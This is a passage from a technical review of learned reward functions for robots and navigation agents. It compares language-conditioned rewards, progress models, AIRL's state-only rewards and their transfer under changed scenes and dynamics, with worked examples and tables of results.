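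In the real-robot test, the robot chose between four executable trajectories, each handling a different object, so the test mostly measured whether it picked the right object. Amin and colleagues supplied the object names, and they acknowledge that noisy descriptions could cause failures they haven't explored. They prove a bound on how much the matching can change a trajectory's score. But the bound is relative to the score the same learned reward would have given without the matching. That score may be wrong for an unfamiliar object, so the bound doesn't guarantee agreement with the person's preference.

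In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) start from camera images instead. Pretrained vision models locate the gripper, the object and the target, then track points on each. A language model writes a short program that turns the points' positions into a measure of progress, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds using five demonstrations. Because the program receives only positions, a change in color or texture matters only if it disrupts the tracking. On a real arm, the same reward worked without retraining when they changed the positions, the camera angle or the objects. The reward still needs a separate success signal because the program provides only shaping.

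### The same knowledge in a policy

GIFT's reward does not change when the clay appears. GPT-4o does all the generalizing, and its matches could equally be given to a policy. If a cloned policy can pack a paintbrush and its input labels the clay as a paintbrush, it may pack the clay too. *Cue the Flow* (2026) takes a similar approach with a frozen policy. A separate module locates the new object named in the instruction, and the object's position steers the policy's movements. This can work when reaching and grasping stay much the same and only the target changes.

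*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have found reliance on spurious features in reward learning and also in behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always on the right during training, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

Masks also help policies, as *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) showed over a year before Masked IRL. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the objects and colors relevant to an instruction, blanked out the rest of the image, and cloned a policy on what remained. The policy never received the instruction. In simulated tabletop tasks with changed textures or added distractors, it succeeded more often than a policy cloned from the full image and the instruction. It also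 handled new wording better, such as "Bring me a fruit" after training on requests for a tomato or an apple. As in LC-RL, the simulator supplied perfect labels for the objects. But Peng and colleagues also tested the method on a real Spot robot, using ordinary vision models to find the objects, and the robot completed two tasks consistently after one demonstration of each.

In *PEEK*, Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model to produce a mask marking the relevant parts of an image and a path for the robot's hand. On a simulated cube-stacking task, an imitated policy succeeded 33.5% of the time without either, 65.6% with the mask, and 73.6% with both. In real-world tests on new scenes and objects, using both multiplied the success rates of two other imitated policies by 2.5 and 3.4.

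The size of these gains can't be compared with those of Masked IRL or GIFT, which are mostly win rates. None of these studies applies the same mask to a reward and a policy and tests both in the same new scenes. They do show that knowledge from language models can improve either one, so the success of Masked IRL and GIFT isn't a reason to prefer rewards to policies.

A mask may still suit a reward better than a policy when the agent has to navigate. A mask based only on the goal would hide doorways, which a policy needs to see but a reward can ignore. This matters less on a tabletop, where the robot can usually reach straight for the target. Peng and colleagues also tested a policy that received both the masked and original images, which would keep doorways visible. The original image also brings back the spurious features, but this policy still handled changed textures and distractors better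 than ordinary cloning did.

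## Changed physics and new tasks under a frozen reward

A new room tests whether a reward still recognizes the goal, while changing the physics in the same scene tests whether the reward still works when actions have different effects. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) ran the second kind of test in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, using AGILE, the baseline method in both navigation studies. They froze a reward that takes the instruction as an input, changed the physics, and trained the existing policy further with that reward.

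### Learning from finished tasks

AGILE's training data pairs each instruction with pictures of the finished task. For "put a red circle above a blue square", the pictures show a red circle directly above a blue square, but not how it got there. A classifier learns to judge whether a picture satisfies an instruction, using these pairs as positive examples and pictures from the agent's attempts as negative ones. The agent learns by trial and error, earning a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's estimated probability of success is above 50%.

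As the agent improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, and labeling those as failures would teach the classifier to reject successful states. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the classifier's score and use only the lowest quarter as negative examples. With this correction, the learned reward agreed with the true one up to 99.5% of the time. The best performance required about 130,000 example pictures, although 8,000 were enough for the agent to succeed more than half the time.

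AGILE is close to IRL, and Bahdanau and colleagues name IRL and GAIL as their inspiration. But AGILE's data contains no demonstrated behavior from which to infer a reward.

### Blocks that no longer move

The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with colored blocks that it can pick up, carry and drop. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made every red square immovable. Suppose the instruction is to put a red square above a blue circle. During training the agent could carry either block, but now it has to carry the circle to the cell below the square. The finished task looks the same, so a reward that depends only on the picture and the instruction should still be correct.

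The agent's success rate on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. Further training against the frozen reward raised it to 69.3%, recovering 17 of the 46 points lost. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the agent on the same episodes it had practiced on, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on other episodes in the changed world.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from tasks that the change made impossible. Bahdanau and colleagues write that the instructions could still be carried out "in almost all cases", but that seems unlikely under their rules for generating tasks, which place each block in a random cell. If the red square starts in the bottom row, the example instruction is impossible because nothing can go below the square. Every instruction to place one block next to another has the same problem at one of the four walls. Unless the test left out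 such layouts, nearly a fifth of these tasks had no solution. The highest possible score would then be a little over 80%, and the frozen reward would have recovered more than half of the performance the agent could regain.

The rest could come from errors in the reward or from too little training. Fine-tuning a second agent on the true reward in the changed world would have helped to separate the two. Bahdanau and colleagues had a program that computed the true reward, but their text and appendices don't describe this control.

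The experiment shows that a frozen reward can help a policy adapt to new physics. It is weaker evidence about how rewards compare with imitated policies. The 52% figure is for a policy that was trained with AGILE's reward but not under the changed physics. AGILE's data contains no actions, so nobody could have cloned a policy from it.

### Rewards that measure progress

Current work on robot arms uses the same design to teach new tasks. In *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the reward is a network that watches a video of the robot and estimates how much of the instruction it has completed. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration should score 0.5, and the last frame should score 1. A video of some other task should score 0 throughout. Training minimizes

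$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2$$

where $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$, $z$ is the instruction, $T$ is the number of frames and $o^{\text{other}}$ is a video of a different task.

Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so Zhang and colleagues create them by playing part of a video backwards. If the robot has just grasped a cup, the reversed frames look as if it dropped the cup and pulled away, and the network learns to lower its estimate.

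In the simulated experiments, the reward network trained on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. The policy first trained on the demonstrations, scored by the learned reward, and then practiced a new task with the reward frozen.

The new tasks took place in the same setting but needed different movements, such as closing a window after training on opening one. After 100,000 steps of practice on eight such tasks, agents trained with ReWiND's reward succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over the middle half of the runs. The best rival reward, Video-Language Critic, reached about 40%, and a pretrained policy with no practice was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably, so the result may not extend to tasks where it starts with no useful behavior.

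In addition to the frozen reward for progress, the agent received a bonus of 200 for each success. This was more than it could earn from progress in a whole episode, since episodes lasted at most 128 steps and the progress reward was about 1 or less per step. But agents trained on the bonus alone also stayed close to zero. The progress reward apparently led the agent to its first successes, and the bonus then reinforced them.

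On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic, the rate rose only from 8% to 10%. Two tasks were familiar from training, and the other three were variants with more clutter, a plate in a new place, or new wording ("fruit-colored object"). A person supplied the success signal and reset the scene between attempts.

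LC-RL's agent without a map learned from scratch and almost never found the goal. ReWiND's agent starts with a policy that already moves sensibly, so the reward has to guide less exploration. In the real-robot tests, Zhang and colleagues found that this policy's initial performance strongly predicted how well it would learn, and that their method didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task.

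### The same reward in a changed scene

ReWiND's reward transfers to new tasks more easily than to new scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the public recordings, without demonstrations from the simulated setting, its score for ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues compared their reward, which uses tracked points, with one that uses raw images. The task was to open a box with a real robot arm. They trained each reward on the original setup, froze it, and then gave the robot 30 minutes of practice in a changed setup. The table shows successes out of 20.

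| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND's reward | Tracked-point reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned about 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Slow learning may explain part of ReWiND's shortfall. In the original setup, its reward brought the robot to 8 successes out of 20 after 20 minutes and 20 out of 20 after 40 minutes, so 30 minutes might not have been enough even there. But complete failure after a 10-centimeter shift suggests that the reward was also inaccurate in the shifted scene. The tracked-point reward avoids much of this problem by measuring positions relative to the objects. However, it does not take an instruction as input, and Xu and colleagues learn a separate reward for each task.

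Progress rewards may also work less well than AGILE's when the physics changes. If every demonstration shows the red square moving toward the blue circle, a network trained on progress might give little reward for carrying the circle instead. AGILE's classifier would fully reward the result, but it gives no guidance along the way. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that rewards that follow demonstrations favor one solution and are undefined in states the demonstrations don't cover. Its own language-conditioned reward, which learns to rank states, made good predictions in new settings, but the paper reports training policies with it only on tasks the reward had already seen.

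Another way to handle changed physics is to learn the new physics first. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a robot with a learned simulator of its surroundings, part of which predicts the reward. After the robot is damaged, the method freezes the reward part, updates the simulator's dynamics from new experience, and retrains the policy inside the simulator with 2,048 updates for every real step. This reduces risky practice on the real robot, but the frozen part must still give sensible rewards after the rest of the simulator has changed. The method doesn't use language, so it is stronger evidence for frozen rewards in general than for language-conditioned ones.

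### Improving a pretrained policy

The closest comparison with a strong imitated policy comes from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*. They trained a reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates progress and success, and learns to pick the better of two videos. These video comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, which often have no obvious progress score.

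Liang and colleagues then used Robometer, without training it further, to fine-tune π0, a general-purpose robot policy pretrained on demonstrations. On one real task, success rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. Fine-tuning with the reward model from *RoboReward* reached 55%. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the results with the two rewards differ by only six successes on the first task and by ten on the second.

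RoboReward's model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer also had to detect success without human help, and people only reset the scene. A frozen reward can therefore guide practice without people judging success, but if its scores don't match the instruction, practice can make the policy better at the wrong task.

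*RoboReward* includes the control that AGILE's experiment lacks, a policy fine-tuned on the true reward. On three simulated manipulation tasks, learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the true reward, while a learned yes-or-no judgment of success did much worse. On a real robot, the learned reward worked better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose Google model, but not as well as rewards given by people. The learned rewards in simulation were trained on the same three tasks, so the near tie shows what a learned reward can do in familiar conditions, but not how much of AGILE's gap in the changed world came from the reward.

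In the same simulated tests, a reward's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of policies trained on it. This may be compatible with the earlier cases in which an accurate reward produced bad behavior, because the recordings came from the same tasks and the comparison included rewards from several stages of training, some presumably quite poor. Measuring accuracy may help weed out bad rewards but still miss an error that matters only in a new scene.

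Rewards that aren't learned from demonstrations can also improve imitated policies. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, fine-tuned a pretrained policy for navigation and manipulation in simulation. A language model divided each task into steps, and a vision-language model estimated progress through them. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by up to 56 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, the method beat other ways of fine-tuning by up to 10 points.

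Very little of that gain can count as evidence for a frozen learned reward. The progress estimates guided only the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, giving the agent an initial estimate of how promising each situation was. After that, the policy trained on the true success signal and a measure of its own confidence. The language model also received a description of all the rooms and objects, which gave it some of the information that LC-RL's planner got from a map.

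### Why these rewards aren't IRL

ReWiND, Robometer, RoboReward and the tracked-point reward learn from recordings, while Yong and colleagues' reward uses existing models. None of the five is an IRL method. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes most current robot reward models as predicting progress, preferences or success.

Unlike maximum-entropy IRL, a progress model doesn't need the dynamics or any assumption about why the demonstrator chose a path. It learns to predict a frame's position in a video. If demonstrators always pause before grasping a cup, a progress model may reward the pause, because the later frames of the pause have higher targets. IRL could in principle assign no reward to the pause, although it might also learn to reward pausing if every demonstration includes a pause.

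The robot results therefore support the part of Fu and colleagues' argument about keeping a reward and training against it in a new situation, but they don't show that IRL is a good way to get that reward. IRL's main attraction was that it needed only demonstrations, and progress models can now learn from demonstrations too, without solving a planning problem after every update.

### Practice or more demonstrations?

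A frozen reward lets a policy practice, but the success rates don't reflect the time and human work this takes. ReWiND's hour of practice on the real arms covered 50,000 steps, which is at least 200 attempts at a limit of 250 steps each, and every attempt was followed by a human reset. At 30 steps per second, ten 250-step demonstrations would take less than two minutes of robot movement. A person who has to stay with the robot for an hour could instead record quite a few demonstrations of the new task and train the policy on those.

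Zhang and colleagues don't test this alternative, and it might not have worked with their policy. They had already given it ten demonstrations of each training task, yet its average success rate before practice was 12%. Even if all its successes came from the two familiar tasks, its average success rate on those would have been only 30%. Their policy was small and trained from scratch, so a larger pretrained one might make better use of a few extra demonstrations.

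*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that updates a pretrained policy during a single attempt at the task, without separate practice, using progress estimates from an existing reward model. One attempt provides too little data to learn which situations lead to success, so the method relies on the immediate change in estimated progress. It depends especially on the reward being right in the new scene, because there is no second attempt in which to correct a mistake.

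## State-only rewards in a shifted maze and a damaged robot

AGILE's reward was based on pictures of finished tasks, so it couldn't depend on how the agent moved the blocks. A reward learned from demonstrated behavior can depend on how the agent acts, so it may lead the agent to reproduce the demonstrations perfectly and still send it the wrong way once actions have different effects.

An example world has a start, a goal and a dead end. From the start, "left" leads to the goal and "right" leads to the dead end, and the agent stays forever in whichever one it reaches. The true reward is 1 for every step at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the goal has a value of $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, the dead end has a value of 0, and the start has a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

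Using these three values as potentials for shaping gives a second reward:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Start, right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 |
| Goal, stay | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Dead end, stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both rewards make left better than right by 9 units. A maximum-entropy demonstrator would go right about once in 8,100 attempts under either reward, so no number of demonstrations could show which one it was following.

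If the two actions swap destinations, right is worth 9 and left is worth 0 under the true reward, so the agent goes right and reaches the goal. But if a program has stored the shaped reward as a fixed number for each state and action, left still earns 0 and right still earns −9, so the agent goes left into the dead end.

Recalculating the shaping term with the new destinations would correctly give −9 for left and 0 for right, but the stored numbers were calculated with the old destinations. They put no penalty on the demonstrator's usual action and a large one on the alternative, so an agent that trains on them learns the demonstrator's old policy again.

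### Rewards that survive any change of dynamics

Two years before LC-RL, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which learned rewards avoid this problem. They call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They state two theorems for the case where the true reward depends only on the state:

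1. Suppose a learned state-only reward gives the right policy in the training environment, and the training dynamics meet a condition called decomposability. Then the learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics.
2. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

The proof of the first theorem starts from a fact about maximum-entropy policies. Two rewards produce the same policy exactly when their $Q$-values differ by some amount $f(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action. Substituting this into the equation for $Q$ gives

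$$r'(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $r'$ the learned one. So the two can differ only by a shaping term. But neither reward depends on the action, so $\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ can't depend on it either. If every action has one definite outcome, all the states that the agent can reach in one step from $s$ must have the same $f$. In the three-place world, the goal and the dead end must therefore have the same potential, which rules out the potentials of 10 and 0 that caused the failure.

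Decomposability extends this equality to every state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Then $f$ is the same in every state, so the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change the best policy, as long as the agent can't end the episode early.

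The three-place world isn't decomposable, because no action leads back to the start. A state-only reward could assign the start any value, such as 5, without changing the demonstrator's behavior, since the agent always spends exactly one step there. This reward would still work after the swap. But if the new dynamics let the agent wait at the start, it would stay there and collect 5 per step instead of going to the goal for 1 per step.

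If the agent could have waited in the original world, demonstrations of it promptly leaving the start would have ruled this reward out. Fu, Luo and Levine also give the option to stay put in every state as an example of how to meet the condition, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. They write that all their test environments meet the condition.

The first theorem needs a qualification when outcomes are random. The proof requires every possible next state to have the same potential, but only the average potential has to be the same for each action. For example, if an elevator goes to a random floor whichever button the passenger presses, every floor is linked to every other, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the passenger's choices reveal nothing about which floor they want, and any state-only reward fits those choices equally well.

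The second theorem is too strong as worded. Its proof is one three-state example, similar to the one above, in which a reward attached to the actions fails after a swap. This shows that action-dependent rewards can fail, but the theorem also excludes every reward that depends on the next state, and some of those are safe, such as the recalculated shaping above.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

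AIRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in the same paper, trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. The classifier has a fixed form:

$$D = \frac{\exp f}{\exp f + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action, and $f$ is a learned function. Ideally, training ends when the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator and the classifier does no better than chance, so that $D = 1/2$ everywhere. At that point $\exp f$ equals the demonstrator's probability of taking the action, so $f$ is the logarithm of that probability.

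In the three-place world, the logarithm is about 0 for left and −9 for right, which is the shaped reward that failed. With no restriction on $f$, AIRL therefore learns a copy of the policy. To prevent this, $f$ gets a particular structure:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the state-only reward, and $h$ is a potential that can absorb the shaping. After training, $g$ is the part to transfer.

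The three-place world shows how the separation works. The values of $f$ for left and right give two equations:

$$0 = g(\text{start}) + 0.9\,h(\text{goal}) - h(\text{start})$$
$$-9 = g(\text{start}) + 0.9\,h(\text{dead end}) - h(\text{start})$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that $h$ is 10 higher at the goal than at the dead end. In both places the agent can only stay, so $f$ is 0 and $g$ must equal $0.1h$. The reward $g$ is therefore 1 higher at the goal than at the dead end, as it should be. The equations don't determine $g(\text{start})$, because the world isn't decomposable.

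Fu, Luo and Levine prove the general version for deterministic, decomposable dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. If training reaches the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value function plus a constant. They also ran tests in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where leaving one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version that could also use the action learned a shaped reward.

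### The maze and the ant

On the project's website, Fu, Luo and Levine say that inverse reinforcement learning is usually tested by retraining an agent in the environment where it learned the reward, which they compare to testing a model on its training set. They wanted rewards that could move from a laboratory to a home, and tested them in two changed environments.

In the first test, a point has to reach a target in a small maze. During training it must go around the left side of a wall, but at test time the wall has moved and it must go around the right. The second test uses the simulated four-legged ant, which learns to run forward with all its legs working. The simulator then disables and shrinks the two front legs.

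For each test, they learned a reward in the original environment, then used it to train a new policy in the changed one. Besides AIRL, they tested GAN-GCL, an adversarial form of guided cost learning that classifies whole paths instead of single steps. They also ran a policy trained with GAIL in the changed environment without further training. The table gives average scores under the true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

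| Method | What transfers | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | Reward that can use the action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | Reward that can use the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | Policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the damaged ant, it reached 41% of the true reward's score, but every other method failed to move the ant forward. The original ant ran sideways. With the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn toward its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

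Agents trained on AIRL's other reward are a control for the effect of extra practice. They also practiced in the changed maze, but they scored −31.2, about the same as the policy that had no practice there (−29.9). Practice didn't help because the reward was effectively a copy of the old policy and encouraged them to take the old path, which the wall now blocked.

GAN-GCL also failed with a state-only reward, so that kind of reward isn't enough for transfer by itself. Fu, Luo and Levine found that GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original tasks, so it had little to transfer.

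Both tests also make transfer relatively easy in one respect, because neither requires the reward to recognize anything unfamiliar. Only the wall moved in the maze, so a reward for being near one fixed point would still work. The ant's task is to go forward, which is the same direction with two legs as with four. In both tests, AIRL's $g$ was a linear function of the inputs, which leaves less room for spurious bumps in the reward than a deep network does.

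### What the restriction costs

A state-only reward can't represent a preference about actions. If the instruction is to save battery power, for example, the true reward depends on the robot's motor commands, so the first theorem doesn't apply.

Fu, Luo and Levine measured how well AIRL imitates the demonstrator in an unchanged environment, with and without the state-only restriction. The table gives average scores over five runs.

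| Task | AIRL, can use the action | AIRL, state-only | Demonstrator | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 | −654.5 |
| Ant | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 | −108.1 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 | −11.5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 | −988.4 |

Restricting the reward to states reduced performance only slightly in the first three tasks, but on Half-Cheetah it removed about a third of the improvement over random actions. The paper doesn't explain this loss. One possible reason is that the standard Half-Cheetah reward penalizes large motor commands, which a state-only reward can't express. But the standard versions of the other tasks have such penalties too, so this may not be the whole explanation.

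The state-only restriction can also help when the dynamics stay the same. In the Arctic shipping study, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested a version of AIRL with the original split between $g$ and $h$. New agents trained on its frozen state-only reward reached 80.9% of held-out destinations, compared with about 59% for agents trained on the two neural-network rewards without the split.

GAIL's frozen classifier reached 61.7% in the same study, although its results varied a lot between runs. In theory it should be useless as a reward, because if training fully converged, it would give the same output for every state and action. Actual training evidently stops short of that point, so the classifier retains some useful information.

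### Attempts to repeat the result

Later work supports the ant result but does not always favor AIRL. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that adjusts a state-only reward until the agent visits each kind of state about as often as the demonstrator does. It needs no record of the demonstrator's actions. On the disabled ant, its reward scored 141.1 and one learned with maximum-entropy IRL scored 145.5, both slightly above AIRL's 130.3. The maximum-entropy score is more relevant here because LC-RL also uses maximum-entropy IRL.

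The same table lists −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, apparently by mistake, since the 2017 paper reports that score for the maze and −58.8 for the ant. The policy fails at either score, so the conclusion doesn't change.

Ni and colleagues also reran AIRL on four simulated robots without changing the environment. Even after extensive tuning, it reached 19% of the demonstrator's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on the other three. A new agent trained on the reward AIRL learned for Half-Cheetah scored no higher than zero. New agents trained on the maximum-entropy and f-IRL rewards reached 79% to 102% of the demonstrator's score on all four robots.

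*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) attributes such failures to the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. The 2017 experiments used an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from what the current policy has just done. Ni and colleagues replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also reuses older experience.

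Zhang, Zhou and Zhou tried on-policy and off-policy algorithms both for learning the reward and for training the new agent. They tested three altered mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. The best combination learned the reward with an on-policy algorithm and then trained the new agent with SAC, an off-policy one. In all five tests, these agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward and clearly better than a behaviorally cloned policy that received no further training. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. If these results hold generally, the original ant may have scored below one trained on the true reward because of how it was trained rather than because the learned reward was wrong.

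Their explanation for SAC's poor rewards is less convincing than their results. They argue that off-policy learning is unstable because it reweights old experience by how likely the current policy is to repeat it. SAC doesn't use such weights, so the cause must be something else.

### Does the condition hold in large environments?

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou also object that decomposability is too strict and hard to check. They replace it with a condition on a single matrix $\mathbf{P}$, whose entries give the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator chooses the actions. For a discount factor close to 1, they require

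$$\text{rank}(\mathbf{P} - I) = |S| - 1$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. This means that the only potentials equal to their own average over the next states are constant ones. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou argue that the learned reward can then differ from the true one only by a constant.

The analysis treats $\mathbf{P}$ as random because nobody knows it in a realistic environment. Each row is a set of next-state probabilities drawn at random, without favoring any particular states. The analysis then applies random matrix theory to the singular values of $\mathbf{P} - I$, which measure how far the matrix is from losing rank. Exactly one singular value is zero, and the others cluster around 1 as the number of states grows. The condition therefore holds with high probability, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this.

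This doesn't settle whether rewards transfer in practice, because the rank condition isn't sufficient. The elevator whose buttons do nothing satisfies it, since every floor is equally likely to come next, but we can't infer the reward from the passenger's choices. Averaging over the demonstrator's actions removes the needed information about whether different actions lead to different places.

The random matrices are also a poor model of a house, because they let the agent jump from any state to almost any other. A robot that can step forward, turn or interact has at most four next states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend the proof to environments with a few obstacles, but these restrict the moves from only a small number of states, while in a house every state is restricted. In their maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers got wider. So their transfer tests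 are better evidence for state-only rewards than their theorem is.

### A reward that can use the action

Instead of hiding the action from the reward, a method can try to hide the action's consequences. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, do this in a method called DARL. It builds on GAIL and makes two changes:

- One network compresses the state and another compresses the action before the classifier receives them. Training penalizes the mutual information between the compressed versions and the next state, which is a measure of how well one predicts the other.
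- The program saves the classifier every five rounds and uses the average output of all the saved copies as the reward, to counter the same forgetting that Sapora and colleagues found.

In the three-place world, a reward that gives 0 for left and −9 for right has to encode that left leads to the goal. DARL's penalty is meant to remove that information. The learned reward could still be lower for large motor commands, because that requires no information about where the robot ends up.

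Luo and colleagues learned rewards for four simulated robots under normal gravity. They then trained new agents in environments where gravity varied between attempts, from about half its normal strength to almost double. They measured how often the learned reward and the true reward agreed on whether a policy update was an improvement. DARL's reward agreed with the true one 91% to 94% of the time, while AIRL's state-only reward agreed 29% to 61% of the time, roughly what chance would give.

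New agents trained on DARL's reward performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, while agents trained on the other learned rewards failed. AIRL's policies had imitated the demonstrators reasonably well under normal gravity, so AIRL had learned something about the tasks. But Luo and colleagues used only the final version of the reward from each competing method, which may no longer distinguish bad behavior from good. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the state-only restriction caused AIRL's failure.

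There is better evidence that hiding the next state matters. Without the penalty, DARL's Half-Cheetah reward could train a new agent under the original gravity but not under changed gravity. But the penalty's strength is hard to choose. Luo and colleagues used values from 0.0003 to 1 depending on the robot, and performance was sensitive to the choice. One likely reason is that a robot's next state closely resembles its current one, so a strong penalty also removes information about the current state. A user who doesn't know the true reward would have no obvious way to pick the right value.

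Imitated policies did better in tests that changed gravity and joint damping than in those with the maze and the disabled ant. When only gravity changed, DARL's agents at least matched a GAIL policy transferred without further training. When Luo and colleagues also changed the joint damping, the GAIL policy scored much higher on the ant than an agent trained on DARL's reward. They suggest that the ant's many inputs make it hard to remove information about the dynamics.

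This is a clear case of an imitated policy transferring better than a learned reward, even though the agent using the reward could practice. It suggests that imitation can transfer better when the old behavior still works, as the robot's old gait may under heavier gravity or with stiffer joints. When a path is blocked or a pair of legs is missing, the old behavior is useless, and the agent needs a reward that can lead it to a new one.

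### How far the theorems reach LC-RL

LC-RL's reward depends only on the state, so it can't simply list the demonstrator's actions, as the shaped reward does in the three-place world. Neither paper works out how much further the theorems apply, so any answer is an inference.

The first theorem's conditions look reasonable within a single house. Success depends on where the agent and the object are, not on the latest action. If "interact" does nothing when no object is within reach, the agent can stay put in most states, which links neighboring states. If movements are also deterministic and the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, the reward should still lead a planner to the fruit bowl after someone swaps the robot's left and right turns.

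LC-RL only approximates these conditions. A planner using its reward failed on a third of the training tasks, so the reward didn't reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly. The reward also depends on images rather than on the full state. If two states look the same but only one counts as success, no function of the images can equal the true reward. This could happen when the images don't show whether the agent is still holding the object.

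The theorem guarantees the right reward for each state when the dynamics change but the states stay the same. It doesn't cover a new house, which has states that didn't exist in training. The fruit-bowl detector and the kitchen-table detector are both state-only, so the theorem can't rule out the wrong one. The shifted maze avoids this problem because its target doesn't move.

The constant in the first theorem can also cause harm when one network covers many houses. Suppose the network adds 0.5 to the reward for every view in a training house with wooden floors and adds nothing in one with tiles. Neither house's demonstrations can reveal the mistake, because a constant doesn't change the best policy there. LC-RL's training wouldn't correct it either, since the demonstrator and the model spend the same total number of steps in each house.

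If a new house has both kinds of floor, staying on the wooden floor for LC-RL's 30 steps would earn about 13 extra units of reward at a discount factor of 0.99. Reaching a goal worth 10 units that is 20 steps away on the tiles would earn only 8.2. The theorem doesn't rule out such offsets, and no one has reported whether LC-RL's rewards contain them. Training in houses that each have both kinds of floor would rule them out.

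Zhou and Small's reward for following directions is further from the theorems' assumptions because it takes the action as an input, so nothing prevents it from becoming a copy of the demonstrator's policy. If it did, an agent that practiced on it in a new building would mostly learn to do what an imitated policy would have done there.

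## Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations of the same goal under different dynamics can also separate what the demonstrator wants from how they get it, without restricting the reward to states. If going left no longer leads to the goal, a demonstrator who wants the goal will stop going left, while one who simply likes going left will continue.

The world with a start, a goal and a dead end shows how a second environment helps. Its reward consists of four numbers: one for going left from the start, one for going right, one for each step at the goal and one for each step at the dead end. Two differences determine the choice at the start:

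- $D$ is the reward for going left minus the reward for going right.
- $G$ is the reward per step at the goal minus the reward per step at the dead end.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in one place forever is worth ten times the reward per step, or nine times if the agent arrives one step later. The demonstrator's 9-unit preference for left therefore gives one equation:

$$D + 9G = 9$$

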